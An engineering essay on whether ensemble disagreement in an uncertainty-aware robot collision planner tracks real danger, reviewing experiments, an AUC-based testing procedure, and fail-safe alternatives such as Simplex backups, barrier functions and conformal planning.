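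Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain how image classifiers can be confident about unfamiliar images. A network trained to tell cats from dogs needs only the features that separate the two, so it may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane shares some features with cats. The researchers tested 14 classifiers with several common confidence scores. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, more than 60% of unfamiliar images were also accepted on average.

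These scores came from single networks, but Li, Lu and colleagues argue that an ensemble does not solve the problem. With enough familiar data, its members would all converge on the same solution and stop disagreeing, even on unfamiliar images. In a small experiment that treated only a classifier's last layer as uncertain, more training data made unfamiliar images harder to detect. This is weaker evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks, because their earlier layers also differ. But it suggests that as a robot keeps training in one building, σ may also fall in buildings it has never entered.

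The planner needs a high σ only where the collision prediction is wrong, which is easier to achieve than detecting every unfamiliar image. If the networks correctly predict a collision with an unfamiliar cupboard, the planner can avoid it without a high σ.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) observed an ensemble's disagreement fall while its predictions got worse. They studied the prediction model of Dreamer, a widely used method for learning control from camera images. The model compresses each image into an internal state and predicts each state from the one before. Berger and colleagues trained five extra networks to predict the next internal state and used their disagreement as σ. On four simulated tasks, they started 50-step predictions from the states with the lowest and the highest disagreement, then executed the same actions in the simulator and compared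 the predicted body positions with the simulated ones.

When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, σ was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the error in body position kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the predictions drifting towards situations that were common in training. Once the predicted motion looks familiar, the networks agree about what comes next, even though the real robot is doing something else. The model also predicted higher rewards than the robot actually received. By contrast, when an ensemble that worked directly on the positions and velocities of a simulated runner started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became erratic and its σ stayed high.

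The evidence for the drift is qualitative, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. They also chose unfamiliar starting states that had high disagreement, so the experiment could not reveal unfamiliar states where σ was low from the start. Kahn and colleagues' predictor is less prone to drift than a planner that predicts the robot's motion step by step over a long horizon, because their predictor makes one prediction for the whole horizon from a real image and never uses its own output as an input.

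### When disagreement does track errors

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble can miss its own mistakes when its members are too similar. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) found that the five members of the ANYmal model released by Li, Krause and Hutter share 89% of their parameters, so they can disagree only about information that the shared part preserves. Separately trained networks roughly halved the gap between σ and the actual errors, though they also had more parameters in total.

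The disagreement in the released model was far too small, but it ranked the model's errors well. Over 100-step predictions, its rank correlation with the errors was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. All the data came from one robot walking on flat ground, so the ranking may not hold on a staircase. Singh recommends checking it under the conditions in which the robot will work.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) reports that disagreement between networks can stop tracking prediction error when conditions change. Five networks predicted the future of a simulated runner from images. The rank correlation between their disagreement and their error was 0.68 when the runner used its normal controller, but only 0.03 when it took random actions. In two other families of models, disagreement still tracked error across a range of unusual situations and actions, with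 correlations of 0.78 and 0.42.

A possible remedy is to combine disagreement with a measure of how far an input lies from the training data. In Vakalis's tests, this slightly improved the ranking for the first family of models, which Vakalis had used to develop it, but slightly worsened the ranking for the other two. A builder therefore cannot assume that a correction will work on a different model without testing it there.

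Ensemble disagreement worked well in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), where a language model proposed skills for a robot arm. The model sometimes proposed impossible skills, such as picking up a table, and the networks that score skills sometimes rated these highly. The ensemble's variance was about ten times as large for invalid skills as for familiar ones, so a threshold between them was easy to choose. However, choosing it required examples of invalid skills, and a builder may not have examples of the objects that will confuse a drone.

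Disagreement can also keep a planner from exploiting errors in its model. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) tested a planner for a simulated robot arm that cut off each predicted sequence where the ensemble's disagreement exceeded a threshold. The planner outperformed the controller it started from, but did worse than that controller when the cut-off was removed. The test measured reward, not danger, but the disagreement evidently marked many of the predictions that were too unreliable to plan with.

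### Disagreement about something harmless

A robot's networks may disagree about how far its wheels will slip on a rug, but this hardly matters if there is nothing nearby to hit. Familiar things can also produce high uncertainty. Li, Lu and colleagues found that classifiers were much less certain about familiar photographs that contained several objects, because more than one label could be correct.

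They used the AUC ("area under the curve") to measure how well the uncertainty separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar photograph gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen one of these photographs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was only about 0.6. However, much of this uncertainty is aleatoric, which Kahn and colleagues' σ is meant to exclude.

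Wang provides the most direct evidence that a robot's uncertainty can fail to track danger. The robot had to cross a simulated 10 by 10 metre arena with 8 fixed and 4 moving obstacles. Its laser scanner (lidar) measured distances in 32 directions but not how the obstacles were moving. In each cycle, the planner compared 50 ten-step candidate plans. Wang added one of four penalties to the planning cost and ran 200 episodes per setting, using the same obstacle layouts each time.

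The first penalty was the disagreement about the robot's motion. The second came from a small network trained on past collisions. The third was based on the time until the robot would come within 40 centimetres of an obstacle, and the fourth on the smallest distance to an obstacle along the plan. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a collision and how well each signal ranked collisions above safe cases.

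| Penalty | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about motion | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Trained collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% | Not given |
| Lidar distance | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

To explain the increase, Wang compared σ with the robot's proximity to the nearest obstacle in about 50,000 situations. The correlation was 0.11 overall, so σ accounted for about 1% of the variation in proximity. It was 0.04 in open space, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang attributes the negative correlation to moving obstacles being easy to predict once the scanner has detected them, which makes σ low close to them. σ was often higher in open areas with little training data, so the penalty drove the robot out of those areas.

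Wang describes σ as anti-correlated with safety, but the overall figures show a weak signal, not a reversed one. An AUC of 0.60 means that σ was higher for a collision than for a safe case somewhat more often than not. Only the correlation near moving obstacles is negative, and it is very small. It is also unclear which situations the regional figures cover. Wang defines proximity as minus the distance to the nearest obstacle, which can never be positive, but then counts situations as near obstacles when their proximity is above 0.8.

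### What Wang's result means for a planner that slows down

The most important difference from Kahn and colleagues' planner is that Wang's planner had only the uncertainty penalty to prevent collisions. Kahn and colleagues' planner uses σ only to adjust a predicted collision probability, much like the one from the trained predictor that lowered Wang's collision rate to 14%. Wang's result shows that σ is a poor substitute for such a prediction. Running the trained predictor with and without σ would test whether σ is a useful addition to it.

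The two planners also use the uncertainty of different predictions. Wang's networks may all predict that the robot will move 40 centimetres forward without representing whether a chair is in the way. Kahn and colleagues' networks predict the collision itself, so their disagreement at least reflects uncertainty about collisions. Kahn and colleagues' cost also includes the speed factor that Wang's lacks.

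Wang also writes that the mismatch disappears if the obstacles do not move, and Kahn and colleagues tested their robots only around fixed obstacles. Wang limits the claim to settings that the robot can only partly observe and where a small change in movement can determine whether it collides or passes safely. A drone in an unfamiliar building is in such a setting, and people may walk through the building.

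The increase in collisions may also be due to chance. Each rate comes from 200 episodes and has a 95% interval of about ±6 percentage points. Collisions rose from 52 (26%) to 68 (34%), and if the two groups of episodes were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. A paired test could be more sensitive because the layouts were the same, but the one Wang reports compares the uncertainty penalty with the trained predictor at a weight of 5, not the uncertainty penalty at weights of 0 and 5. Collisions still rose with the weight when Wang changed the scale of σ by up to 50%, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation.

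Wang does not say which model produced the collision rates in the table. The 26% rate without a penalty matches none of the four models elsewhere in the paper, whose rates were 12%, 14%, 18% and 38%. If the model was the ensemble, σ came from only three networks; otherwise it came from 20 dropout samples, which may underestimate the uncertainty.

The lidar penalty's excellent result is not very surprising, because the simulation counts a collision when the robot comes within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, so the distance to the nearest obstacle almost defines a collision. The planner computed this distance from the obstacles' current positions, which Kahn and colleagues' camera-guided robots did not have. The table also omits how often the robot reached its goal, and a robot that keeps far away from everything may not get there. Still, a builder whose robot has a reliable distance sensor should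 use it in the planning cost.

### Measuring how well σ ranks collisions

Wang recommends measuring the AUC before using any signal as a penalty. Suppose three plans that led to a collision had a σ of 0.4, 1.8 and 3.0, and four safe plans had 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0. There are 12 ways to pair a collision with a safe plan. The collision has the higher σ in 8 of them, so the AUC is 8/12, or 0.67. (A tie counts as half.)

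The AUC depends only on how the σ values are ranked, so multiplying every σ by ten would not change it. A good AUC therefore doesn't help in choosing λ_STD, and the calibration methods described earlier are still needed to correct the size of σ.

For Kahn and colleagues' planner, the AUC over all plans can be misleading. Suppose 80 of 100 collisions are with walls that every network recognises, so σ is 0.5. The other 20 are with unfamiliar objects, for which σ is 3, and σ is 1 for all the safe plans. The AUC is then only 0.20, far worse than chance, even though σ is correctly high for the unfamiliar objects. The average logit already makes the robot slow down for the walls, so the test should include only plans for which the average logit gives a low collision probability, for example below 5%. In this example, the AUC among those plans is 1.

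The right test also depends on whether σ has to compare places or plans. For example, σ might be 0.5 for every plan in a familiar corridor, where 2 of 100 plans end in a collision, and 3 for every plan in a strange room, where 20 of 100 do. The AUC would then be 0.73 over both places together but 0.5 within each, because all the plans in a place have the same σ. Such a signal cannot help the robot choose a route, but it is enough for choosing a speed with Kahn and colleagues' cost. A planner with an additive penalty, like Wang's, needs a good AUC among the plans available in the same situation. Wang measured the AUC across situations, so even a higher value would not have shown that the penalty could help the planner choose between plans.

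### A test before and during use

A builder can combine these measurements into the following procedure:

1. Record images in familiar places and in deliberately unfamiliar ones, with glass doors, dim light or wire fences, for example. Do not use these places for training or for choosing λ_STD.
2. Label each candidate plan by whether it would lead to a collision.
3. Among the plans that the average logit marks as safe, compute the AUC of σ for the familiar places, for the unfamiliar places, and for both together. If σ has to choose routes, also compute it within each situation.
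4. Count the collisions that all the networks missed.
5. Reject σ if the AUC is too low.
6. Let the planner control the robot, first in simulation or at harmless speeds, and compare σ with a constant penalty of the same average size.
7. Use the smallest weight that meets the safety target, and keep measuring the AUC while the robot works.

With an accurate map of the test room, a computer can produce the labels in step 2 by checking which of the quadrotor's 190 plans would hit something, so the robot does not have to fly them all. Relying on flights with the penalty switched on would bias the test, because the planner avoids fast plans with a high σ and their outcomes would be missing. The 190 plans for one image share the same scene, so the number of independent tests is closer to the number of scenes than to the number of plans.

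For step 4, *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) defines a useful measure called average wrong agreement. It is the share of comparisons, across all pairs of networks and all test cases, in which both networks give the same wrong answer. Five networks form ten pairs, so a collision that all five miss counts ten times, while one that only two miss counts once. If all five networks miss 5 of 50 collisions and exactly two miss another 10, the average wrong agreement is 60 of 500 comparisons, or 12%. The builder should compute it over collisions alone, because including the many correct predictions for safe plans would lower the figure even if the networks missed the same collisions.

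Wang rejects a signal if its AUC is below 0.65 or its correlation with the outcome is between −0.3 and 0.3. These limits are rules of thumb, and a signal with a correlation of −0.5 would wrongly pass the correlation limit even though it tends to be low where the danger is high. The limits are also unreliable in a small test. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.70 measured on 30 collisions and 300 safe plans has a 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.81. With the same measured AUC, a builder would need about 140 collisions and 1,400 safe plans, all independent, to show that the true AUC exceeds 0.65.

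Step 6 is necessary because a planner can exploit its model's undetected errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns. Suppose 100 of the 190 plans would hit something, and the networks have a 1% chance of confidently marking each of these as safe. If these mistakes were independent, at least one dangerous plan would look safe in 63% of planning cycles, even though an AUC computed over all plans could still be excellent.

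Wang suggests that if the AUC gets worse during use, the robot should fall back on a more directly measured signal, such as a sensor's distance reading. But a robot that has one collision a week would need more than two and a half years to record 140 of them. Near misses provide data sooner. An effective penalty can also lower the measured AUC, because the robot slows down where σ is high and no collision follows, so the warning looks false. To avoid this, the builder can check afterwards whether the robot would have hit something at its normal speed.

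No set of test places can contain every kind of novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "everything else", with cups and skyscrapers as the training examples for the third class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to that class, but often misclassified hamsters and mice. Similarly, a σ that passes a test with glass doors may be too low in front of a mirror or a hanging cable. Even if σ is high in all of 20 unfamiliar places, it could be too low in up to 14% of such places, at 95% confidence. This assumes that the builder drew the 20 places at random from all the unfamiliar places the robot will ever enter.

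## Deciding whether a separate fail-safe controller is still needed

Kahn and colleagues present their planning cost as a replacement for a separate fail-safe controller. Dropping that controller saves design work and makes the robot's motion smoother. But it leaves the robot unprotected when its networks all make the same wrong prediction, when their computer fails, or when slowing down is itself dangerous.

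### The case for dropping it

Kahn and colleagues criticise trained monitors because these may classify an unfamiliar scene as safe. They think an ensemble is more likely to show high uncertainty in such a scene, but do not claim that it always will.

They also object that somebody has to design the fail-safe controller, which must be able to recover the robot from any unsafe situation. The forest drone of Daftry and colleagues, for example, moved sideways or vertically when its monitor reacted. In a narrow corridor, moving sideways would send it into the wall. A planner that scores the same list of plans everywhere needs no special manoeuvre.

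An uncertainty cost also changes the robot's speed gradually. Suppose σ rises from 1.9 to 2.1 while the average logit stays at −4. A monitor with a threshold of 2 would let the robot fly at full speed at 1.9 and stop it at 2.1. With the settings from the earlier examples (λ_STD = 2, λ_COLL = 5, and a squared task cost with a target of 1.6 metres per second), the planner lowers the speed from 0.49 to 0.43 metres per second. If σ then fluctuates around 2, the speed hardly changes, while the monitor would keep switching controllers. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that alternating between two controllers can make a robot unstable if the designer does not manage the switching properly.

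In the 2017 experiments, a human pilot served as a fail-safe for the real quadrotor, so only the model car relied on the planning cost alone.

### Caution without a safety rule

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, tested whether a system can learn for itself which action is cautious. In their simplest task, the system sees a handwritten digit and chooses between eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if the answer is right. The eleventh, a request for help, always earns 0.25. After training on digits, the system sees images of clothing or letters, for which it has never received a reward.

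They trained 2,000 networks to predict the reward. In each of 100 rounds, their algorithm draws N of these networks and improves the system's choices under the k networks that predict the worst results for it. With k = 1 and N = 20, this roughly approximates the CVaR at 5%.

When the algorithm optimised its choice for one image at a time, the 1-of-20 version asked for help on 89% of the clothing images and 68% of the letters, while a system that relied on a single network asked for help on about 2% and 1%. The letters on which the 1-of-20 version did not ask for help, such as "o" and "s", resemble digits. It asked for help on only 2% of familiar digits. When one set of choices had to work for all the clothing images together, it asked for help on only 29% of them. Kahn and colleagues' planner scores its plans separately for each image, so the single-image results are the closer comparison.

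A harder task had no help action. Answering with digit *a* earned a reward of *a* + 1 if it was right and a penalty of (*a* + 2)/9 if it was wrong. Answering 9 could therefore gain 10 or lose 1.22, while answering 0 could gain 1 or lose 0.22. If all ten digits are equally common, a blind guess has the same average reward of −0.1 whichever digit is chosen, so the cautious answer is not obvious. On the clothing images, the cautious versions systematically chose lower digits than the versions that ignored uncertainty.

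In the last task, which was closer to robotics, a simulated car drove along a two-lane road on a small grid. It earned 1 for each space it moved forward and lost twice its current speed when it hit an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches, but in the test they also appeared on the road. The versions that ignored uncertainty drove at full speed almost all the time. The more cautious versions drove more slowly, and hit obstacles less often and at lower speeds. Some of the networks had generalised from obstacles in the ditch to obstacles on the road, and the algorithm gave more weight to their predictions because they predicted the worst outcomes.

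These results support the claim that caution can emerge from an ensemble without a rule for each situation. But this requires enough training experience with a safe option. When the networks had trained on only 1% of the digits, putting more weight on the worst predictions did not make the system ask for help, because the networks had not learned that the help action always gives about the same reward. Similarly, a drone could not learn to hover in strange places if it had hardly ever hovered in familiar ones. The method also assumes that the results of each movement are known and only the rewards are uncertain, and its current form works only for small problems such as the grid.

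Mohammedalamen and colleagues say that Kahn and colleagues' 2017 method builds in prior knowledge about what is safe. This seems right, because the squared speed in the cost is a hand-written assumption that slower is safer. Kahn and colleagues removed the rule for when to intervene, but they still chose the cautious response themselves. Mohammedalamen and colleagues intend their method to "enhance, not replace" human judgement and safety planning.

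### One mistake can defeat both the plan and the caution

The same networks supply both the collision prediction and σ. In the previous section's example, they all missed the glass door, so the robot flew at it at almost full speed, and no part of the planner could correct the mistake.

A separate stop could. Suppose the quadrotor also carries an ultrasonic sensor, which can detect glass, and can brake at 4 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds. At speed v, it needs a distance of

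$$d_{\text{stop}} = 0.3\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4}$$

to stop. At 1.6 metres per second, this is 0.80 metres. If the stop brakes whenever the measured distance falls to d_stop, the robot does not reach the door, whatever the networks predict.

The five networks in an ensemble can share the same mistakes because they all see the same image and learn from the same recorded journeys, so they are not five separate checks. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues that simple redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults in learned components, and recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensors. Nuclear engineers have a similar concern about ordinary software. *GURU* (2026) cites operating experience in which the main worry is a fault that every identical copy shares, and the established defence is to use different designs.

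The benefit of a second system depends on how often it fails at the same time as the planner. If the planner misses one hazard in 100, and an independent stop also misses one in 100, both miss one in 10,000. If the stop also misses half of the hazards that the planner misses, both miss one in 200. Kahn and colleagues' criticism of learned monitors is therefore justified for a monitor that uses the same camera images as the planner, but it does not apply to a stop that measures distance directly.

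The planner can also fail by responding too late, even if its predictions are correct. Nesti and colleagues point out that neural networks usually run on general-purpose operating systems and graphics processors, where the time they take to produce a result can vary widely. If a planning cycle takes a full second, a robot moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 1.6 metres on an old command, and a high σ cannot slow it until the planner has finished. Their system therefore runs the monitor and a simple backup controller in an isolated part of the computer, so that the backup can take over when the network misses its deadline.

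### When slowing down is dangerous

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system saved the aircraft by rolling the wings level and pulling up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system had to perform a recovery maneuver because slowing down would not have ended the dive.

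Low speed is dangerous for a fixed-wing aircraft because lift grows with the square of speed. With λ_COLL = 5, Kahn and colleagues' cost can reduce the speed to a sixth of the target, at which the wings would produce a thirty-sixth of the lift at the same angle of attack. A builder can exclude plans that are too slow to fly, but the planner may then choose the slowest speed at which the aircraft still flies. At 10% above its stall speed, an aircraft can produce at most 1.21 times the lift it needs to stay level, so it has little lift to spare for pulling up or turning away from an obstacle.

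A merging car has to match the speed of the traffic. If the nearest car behind is 60 metres away and travelling at 30 metres per second, its driver has 4 seconds to avoid a collision when the merging car joins at 15 metres per second, and 20 seconds when it joins at 27.

A two-legged robot may have to move quickly to avoid falling. A standard simplified model treats it as an inverted pendulum. Suppose its centre of mass is 0.9 metres high, directly above the standing foot, and moving forward at 1 metre per second. To come to rest, the robot must put its other foot about 0.30 metres ahead of the first. If a cautious planner delays the step by 0.3 seconds, the distance grows to about 0.8 metres, which may be too far to reach.

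In principle, the planning cost can encourage other kinds of caution. Kahn and colleagues suggest applying uncertainty-aware prediction to other future events, and a builder could penalise low altitude in an aircraft or a small margin of balance in a walking robot instead of speed. But the builder then has to know the right response to each danger in advance, which is much of the work that dropping the fail-safe controller was supposed to save.

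### A cost can be outweighed

A planning cost lets an important enough task outweigh safety. If an operator multiplies the task cost by ten for an urgent delivery, the best speed in the strange room, where P̃ is 0.88, rises from 0.30 to 1.6/(1 + 4.4/10), or 1.11 metres per second. This happens even though the robot has learned nothing new about the room. A separate stop would still brake at the same distance for a given speed.

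The advantage of a cost over a hard limit is that the planner can always choose a plan. If a person suddenly steps out in front of the robot, every available plan may violate a hard limit, and somebody must have decided beforehand what the robot should do. The planner of Kahn and colleagues would instead choose the plan with the lowest cost.

A robot can use both an uncertainty-aware planner and a separate fail-safe controller. The planner weighs speed against risk, and the controller changes only the commands that would violate a limit. Hobbs and colleagues call this run time assurance. The controller checks each command regardless of how the planner chose it, so a mistake in the planner's weights cannot remove the limit.

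### Switching when a scene looks new

Richter and Roy published their novelty detector in the same year as Kahn and colleagues' planner but were less optimistic about ensembles. They argued that ensemble and dropout methods may not efficiently give accurate uncertainty estimates for inputs very different from the training data. They instead used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Autoencoders typically reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly, so a poor reconstruction triggers the switch to the safe baseline.

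Besides slowing down, a robot could avoid novel places, or stop and let a person take control, as *Anytime online novelty and change detection for mobile robots* proposes.

The weakness of this approach is that a new scene may be safe. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, give the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings that enters one with black ceilings. A novelty detector may react even though the ceiling's color doesn't affect collisions. If the robot is 50% faster with its network than with its baseline, as in Richter and Roy's test, each false alarm slows it by about a third.

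McAllister and colleagues tried to keep the sensitivity to novelty without these false alarms. Their method works in three steps:

1. Compress the new image with a network trained only on familiar images.
2. Reconstruct several different images from the compressed version, which should now resemble the training data.
3. Run the collision predictor on each of them, and use the spread of its predictions as the uncertainty.

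A black ceiling may change the colours of the reconstructed images, but the collision predictions remain similar. An unfamiliar obstacle should change the contents of the images, and so the predictions. On simulated data and data from a real model car, the method improved four standard uncertainty estimators. For a given share of crashes avoided, the robot could stay autonomous for more of the time. Using reconstruction accuracy alone usually gave a poor balance between avoiding crashes and staying autonomous.

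Kahn and Levine worked on both this paper and the 2017 one, but the claims about guarantees are more cautious here. McAllister and colleagues write that their method has no concrete guarantee on realistic unfamiliar inputs, and that they know of no method that does.

### A verified backup behind a monitor

The Simplex architecture combines an untrusted high-performance controller with a simple backup and a monitor that decides which of them controls the robot. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as

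$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in the safe set} \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where u_des is the command that the main controller wants, u_b is the backup's command, and u_act is the command that the robot executes.

The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. For the quadrotor with the ultrasonic sensor, the safe set contains the states in which the distance to the obstacle is at least d_stop. If its brakes were half as strong, it would need 1.12 metres instead of 0.80 to stop from full speed, so the safe set would be smaller.

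This definition answers Kahn and colleagues' objection that a fail-safe controller must recover from arbitrary situations. The monitor switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the robot safe, so the backup only has to handle situations where that is possible. It also doesn't have to complete the task, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. Braking to a stop is therefore often enough, if a stopped robot is safe.

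The safe set can be difficult to find. Nesti and colleagues built one system for a balancing pendulum and another for a wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner. They could calculate the pendulum's safe set from its equations of motion. For the rover, they instead limited speed and distance to obstacles, because equations that cover every unsafe situation are hard to write. They report that the fallback prevented faults from the learned controllers in both systems. The rover's limits are easier to build but provide weaker evidence of safety, because they aren't derived from a complete model.

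If the safe set is much smaller than necessary, the backup will intervene too often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the guarantees of precomputed switching conditions depend on the accuracy of the underlying certificates, and restrictive certificates make the system too conservative.

### Reachability and barrier functions

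Reachability analysis calculates all the states the robot might reach from its current one, given limited disturbances. If none of them is unsafe, the robot may continue. The calculation can be too slow for a small computer, and it becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows. Kahn and colleagues also object that it cannot handle rich sensor data such as camera images. A builder can avoid this by running the analysis on measured distances and using the images only in the planner, but the analysis then protects the robot only from obstacles that the distance sensor detects.

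A control barrier function produces a limit that tightens gradually. It uses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In discrete time, every command has to satisfy

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k)$$

where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, the robot may use up at most a fifth of its remaining margin in each step.

Suppose a robot is moving straight towards a wall, and let h be its distance to a line 20 centimetres in front of the wall. If the robot may cover at most a fifth of h in each 0.1-second step, its speed may not exceed 2h per second. The limit is 1.6 metres per second when the robot is 0.8 metres from the line, 1 metre per second at 0.5 metres, and 0.2 metres per second at 0.1 metres. The robot never crosses the line if the distances are right and it follows its commands. Braking along this limit requires about 3.2 metres per second squared,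 which the quadrotor in the example can manage.

A separate filter can also slow a robot gradually. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters based on barrier functions that change the planner's commands smoothly and as little as possible. However, the limit such a filter imposes depends on measured distance, not on σ, so the filter would not slow a robot in an unfamiliar room until the robot came close to something its sensor could detect.

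Zhou and colleagues combine a barrier function with the conformal intervals described earlier. They calculate an interval for the left side of the inequality minus the right side, and require the lower end of the interval to be at least zero. This allows for motion noise whose distribution is unknown. Their method still needs a function h that correctly describes the obstacle, so it does not solve the problem of an unseen glass door.

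### Conformal robust planning

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) uses uncertainty to keep a robot further from obstacles. One network predicts how the robot will move, and another predicts the size and direction of the first network's error. Weighted conformal prediction then scales the predicted error so that it covers the actual error in a chosen share of cases. The planner surrounds the path with a tube of positions the robot could end up in because of these errors, and requires the whole tube to avoid the obstacles.

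In a test of the method, a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables had to avoid a sphere with a radius of 0.8 metres. The training data did not cover a layer 0.2 metres thick around the sphere, where a stronger downward acceleration acted on the quadcopter. The planner with the tube succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, and one of its two failures was a numerical problem that did not cause a collision. A planner that used the learned motion model without any safety margin succeeded in 4 of 10.

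If the two sets of runs were independent, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 17% of the time. The average smallest distance to the obstacle was almost the same with the tube (0.809 metres) as without it (0.804 metres). These distances appear to be measured from the centre of the sphere, which would leave an average clearance of less than a centimetre in both cases. The experiment also included no planner that penalises σ, so it does not show whether the tube is better than Kahn and colleagues' cost function.

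In one test, a simulated car had to cross unfamiliar ground to get from one familiar area to another. It failed in none of 10 runs with the tube, in one with an error margin of the same width in every direction, and in two without a margin. When the car stayed in familiar areas, all three planners succeeded every time.

The guarantee weakens as the robot keeps replanning. Srinivasan and colleagues allowed a miss rate of 0.1/15, or 0.67%, for each step, so that a 15-step plan would have at least a 90% chance of staying safe in familiar conditions. The miss rates add up over successive planning cycles, so the guaranteed probability falls to 50% after 75 cycles and to zero after 150. One cycle took 222 milliseconds on average, so the guarantee for a quadcopter that replanned as fast as it could would reach zero after 33 seconds, although its actual probability of staying safe may be much higher.

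The guarantee also weakens in unfamiliar conditions, by an amount that depends on how much the errors differ from those in the calibration data. The proof that limits this loss assumes that the errors change gradually from one state to another. In one of the car tests, the actual errors at first fell outside the predicted range and returned to it only as the car collected new data. The robot is therefore least protected just after it enters an unfamiliar area.

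Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the obstacles' positions are known but the robot's exact motion is not, while Kahn and colleagues assume roughly the reverse. The table compares the assumptions behind all these approaches.

| Approach | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Planning cost with σ | σ is high where predictions are dangerously wrong, and slower is safer | None |
| Switching on novelty | The detector recognises new scenes, and the baseline behaviour is safe | None if the detector misses a new scene |
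| Simplex | The monitor knows the robot's state, and the backup works throughout the safe set | The robot stays in the safe set |
| Reachability analysis | The motion model and the limits on disturbances are correct | The robot avoids the unsafe states it checks for |
| Barrier function | The distance to danger and the motion model are correct | The robot stays in the safe set |
| Conformal robust planning | Obstacles are known, and model errors change gradually | The robot avoids obstacles with a probability that falls with each replanning |

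### What a certifier can check

Commercial aviation is an extreme example of how much evidence a certifier may want. Hobbs and colleagues cite a limit of one failure per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) for the most serious failures. To demonstrate this at 95% confidence by testing alone, a drone would have to fly for about 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, without such a failure. The earlier test results might also no longer apply once the networks are retrained, and Kahn and colleagues retrain theirs after every iteration.

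A separate backup reduces the work of certification, because the certifier can concentrate on the monitor, the backup and the sensors they use. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification does not get harder as the main controller gets more complex, and need not be repeated when the main controller changes. But the proof applies to a model of the robot, so it gives little assurance if the real robot behaves very differently. Hobbs and colleagues also do not regard a backup as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

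Robot safety standards generally treat stopping as a separate function. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, requires a protective stop. Its 2011 edition also limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second when a person operates it manually at reduced speed. The 2025 revision incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, addresses stopping, speed control and stability separately, so a robot that moves slowly must still meet the stability requirement.

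Road vehicles need a gentler response than an immediate stop. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver does not take over when asked. The vehicle normally slows at no more than 4 metres per second squared, so stopping from 130 kilometres per hour takes at least 9 seconds and 163 metres, and the vehicle must keep steering throughout. A planner that only selects the slowest plan when σ is high does not meet this requirement.

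### A decision procedure

1. **Check whether slowing down is safe in every state the robot can reach.** If it isn't, design the safe response first, such as climbing, taking a step or leaving the lane. A high σ can then make the robot respond earlier or keep a greater distance, but it should not control the speed directly.
2. **Calculate the energy of a collision at the robot's top speed.** The planned cautious speed is the wrong figure to use, because the robot may move at full speed when σ is too low. A 3-kilogram robot vacuum cleaner moving at 0.3 metres per second has a kinetic energy of 0.14 joules. A 500-kilogram warehouse vehicle at 1.6 metres per second has 640 joules.
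3. **Use the cost alone if that collision is acceptable.** This is reasonable for the vacuum cleaner in a room without stairs, and for a small model car on a test track. The same cost would not protect the vacuum cleaner from falling down a staircase, since its predictor estimates only collisions.
4. **Let a person act as the fail-safe during supervised learning, if there is enough time to react.** With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and the same brakes as before, the pilot of the quadrotor must take over at least 1.12 metres before the obstacle.
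5. **Otherwise, add an independent stop beneath the planner.** It should have its own distance sensor, run separately from the networks, and be able to override every command. It should not need σ to decide when to brake.
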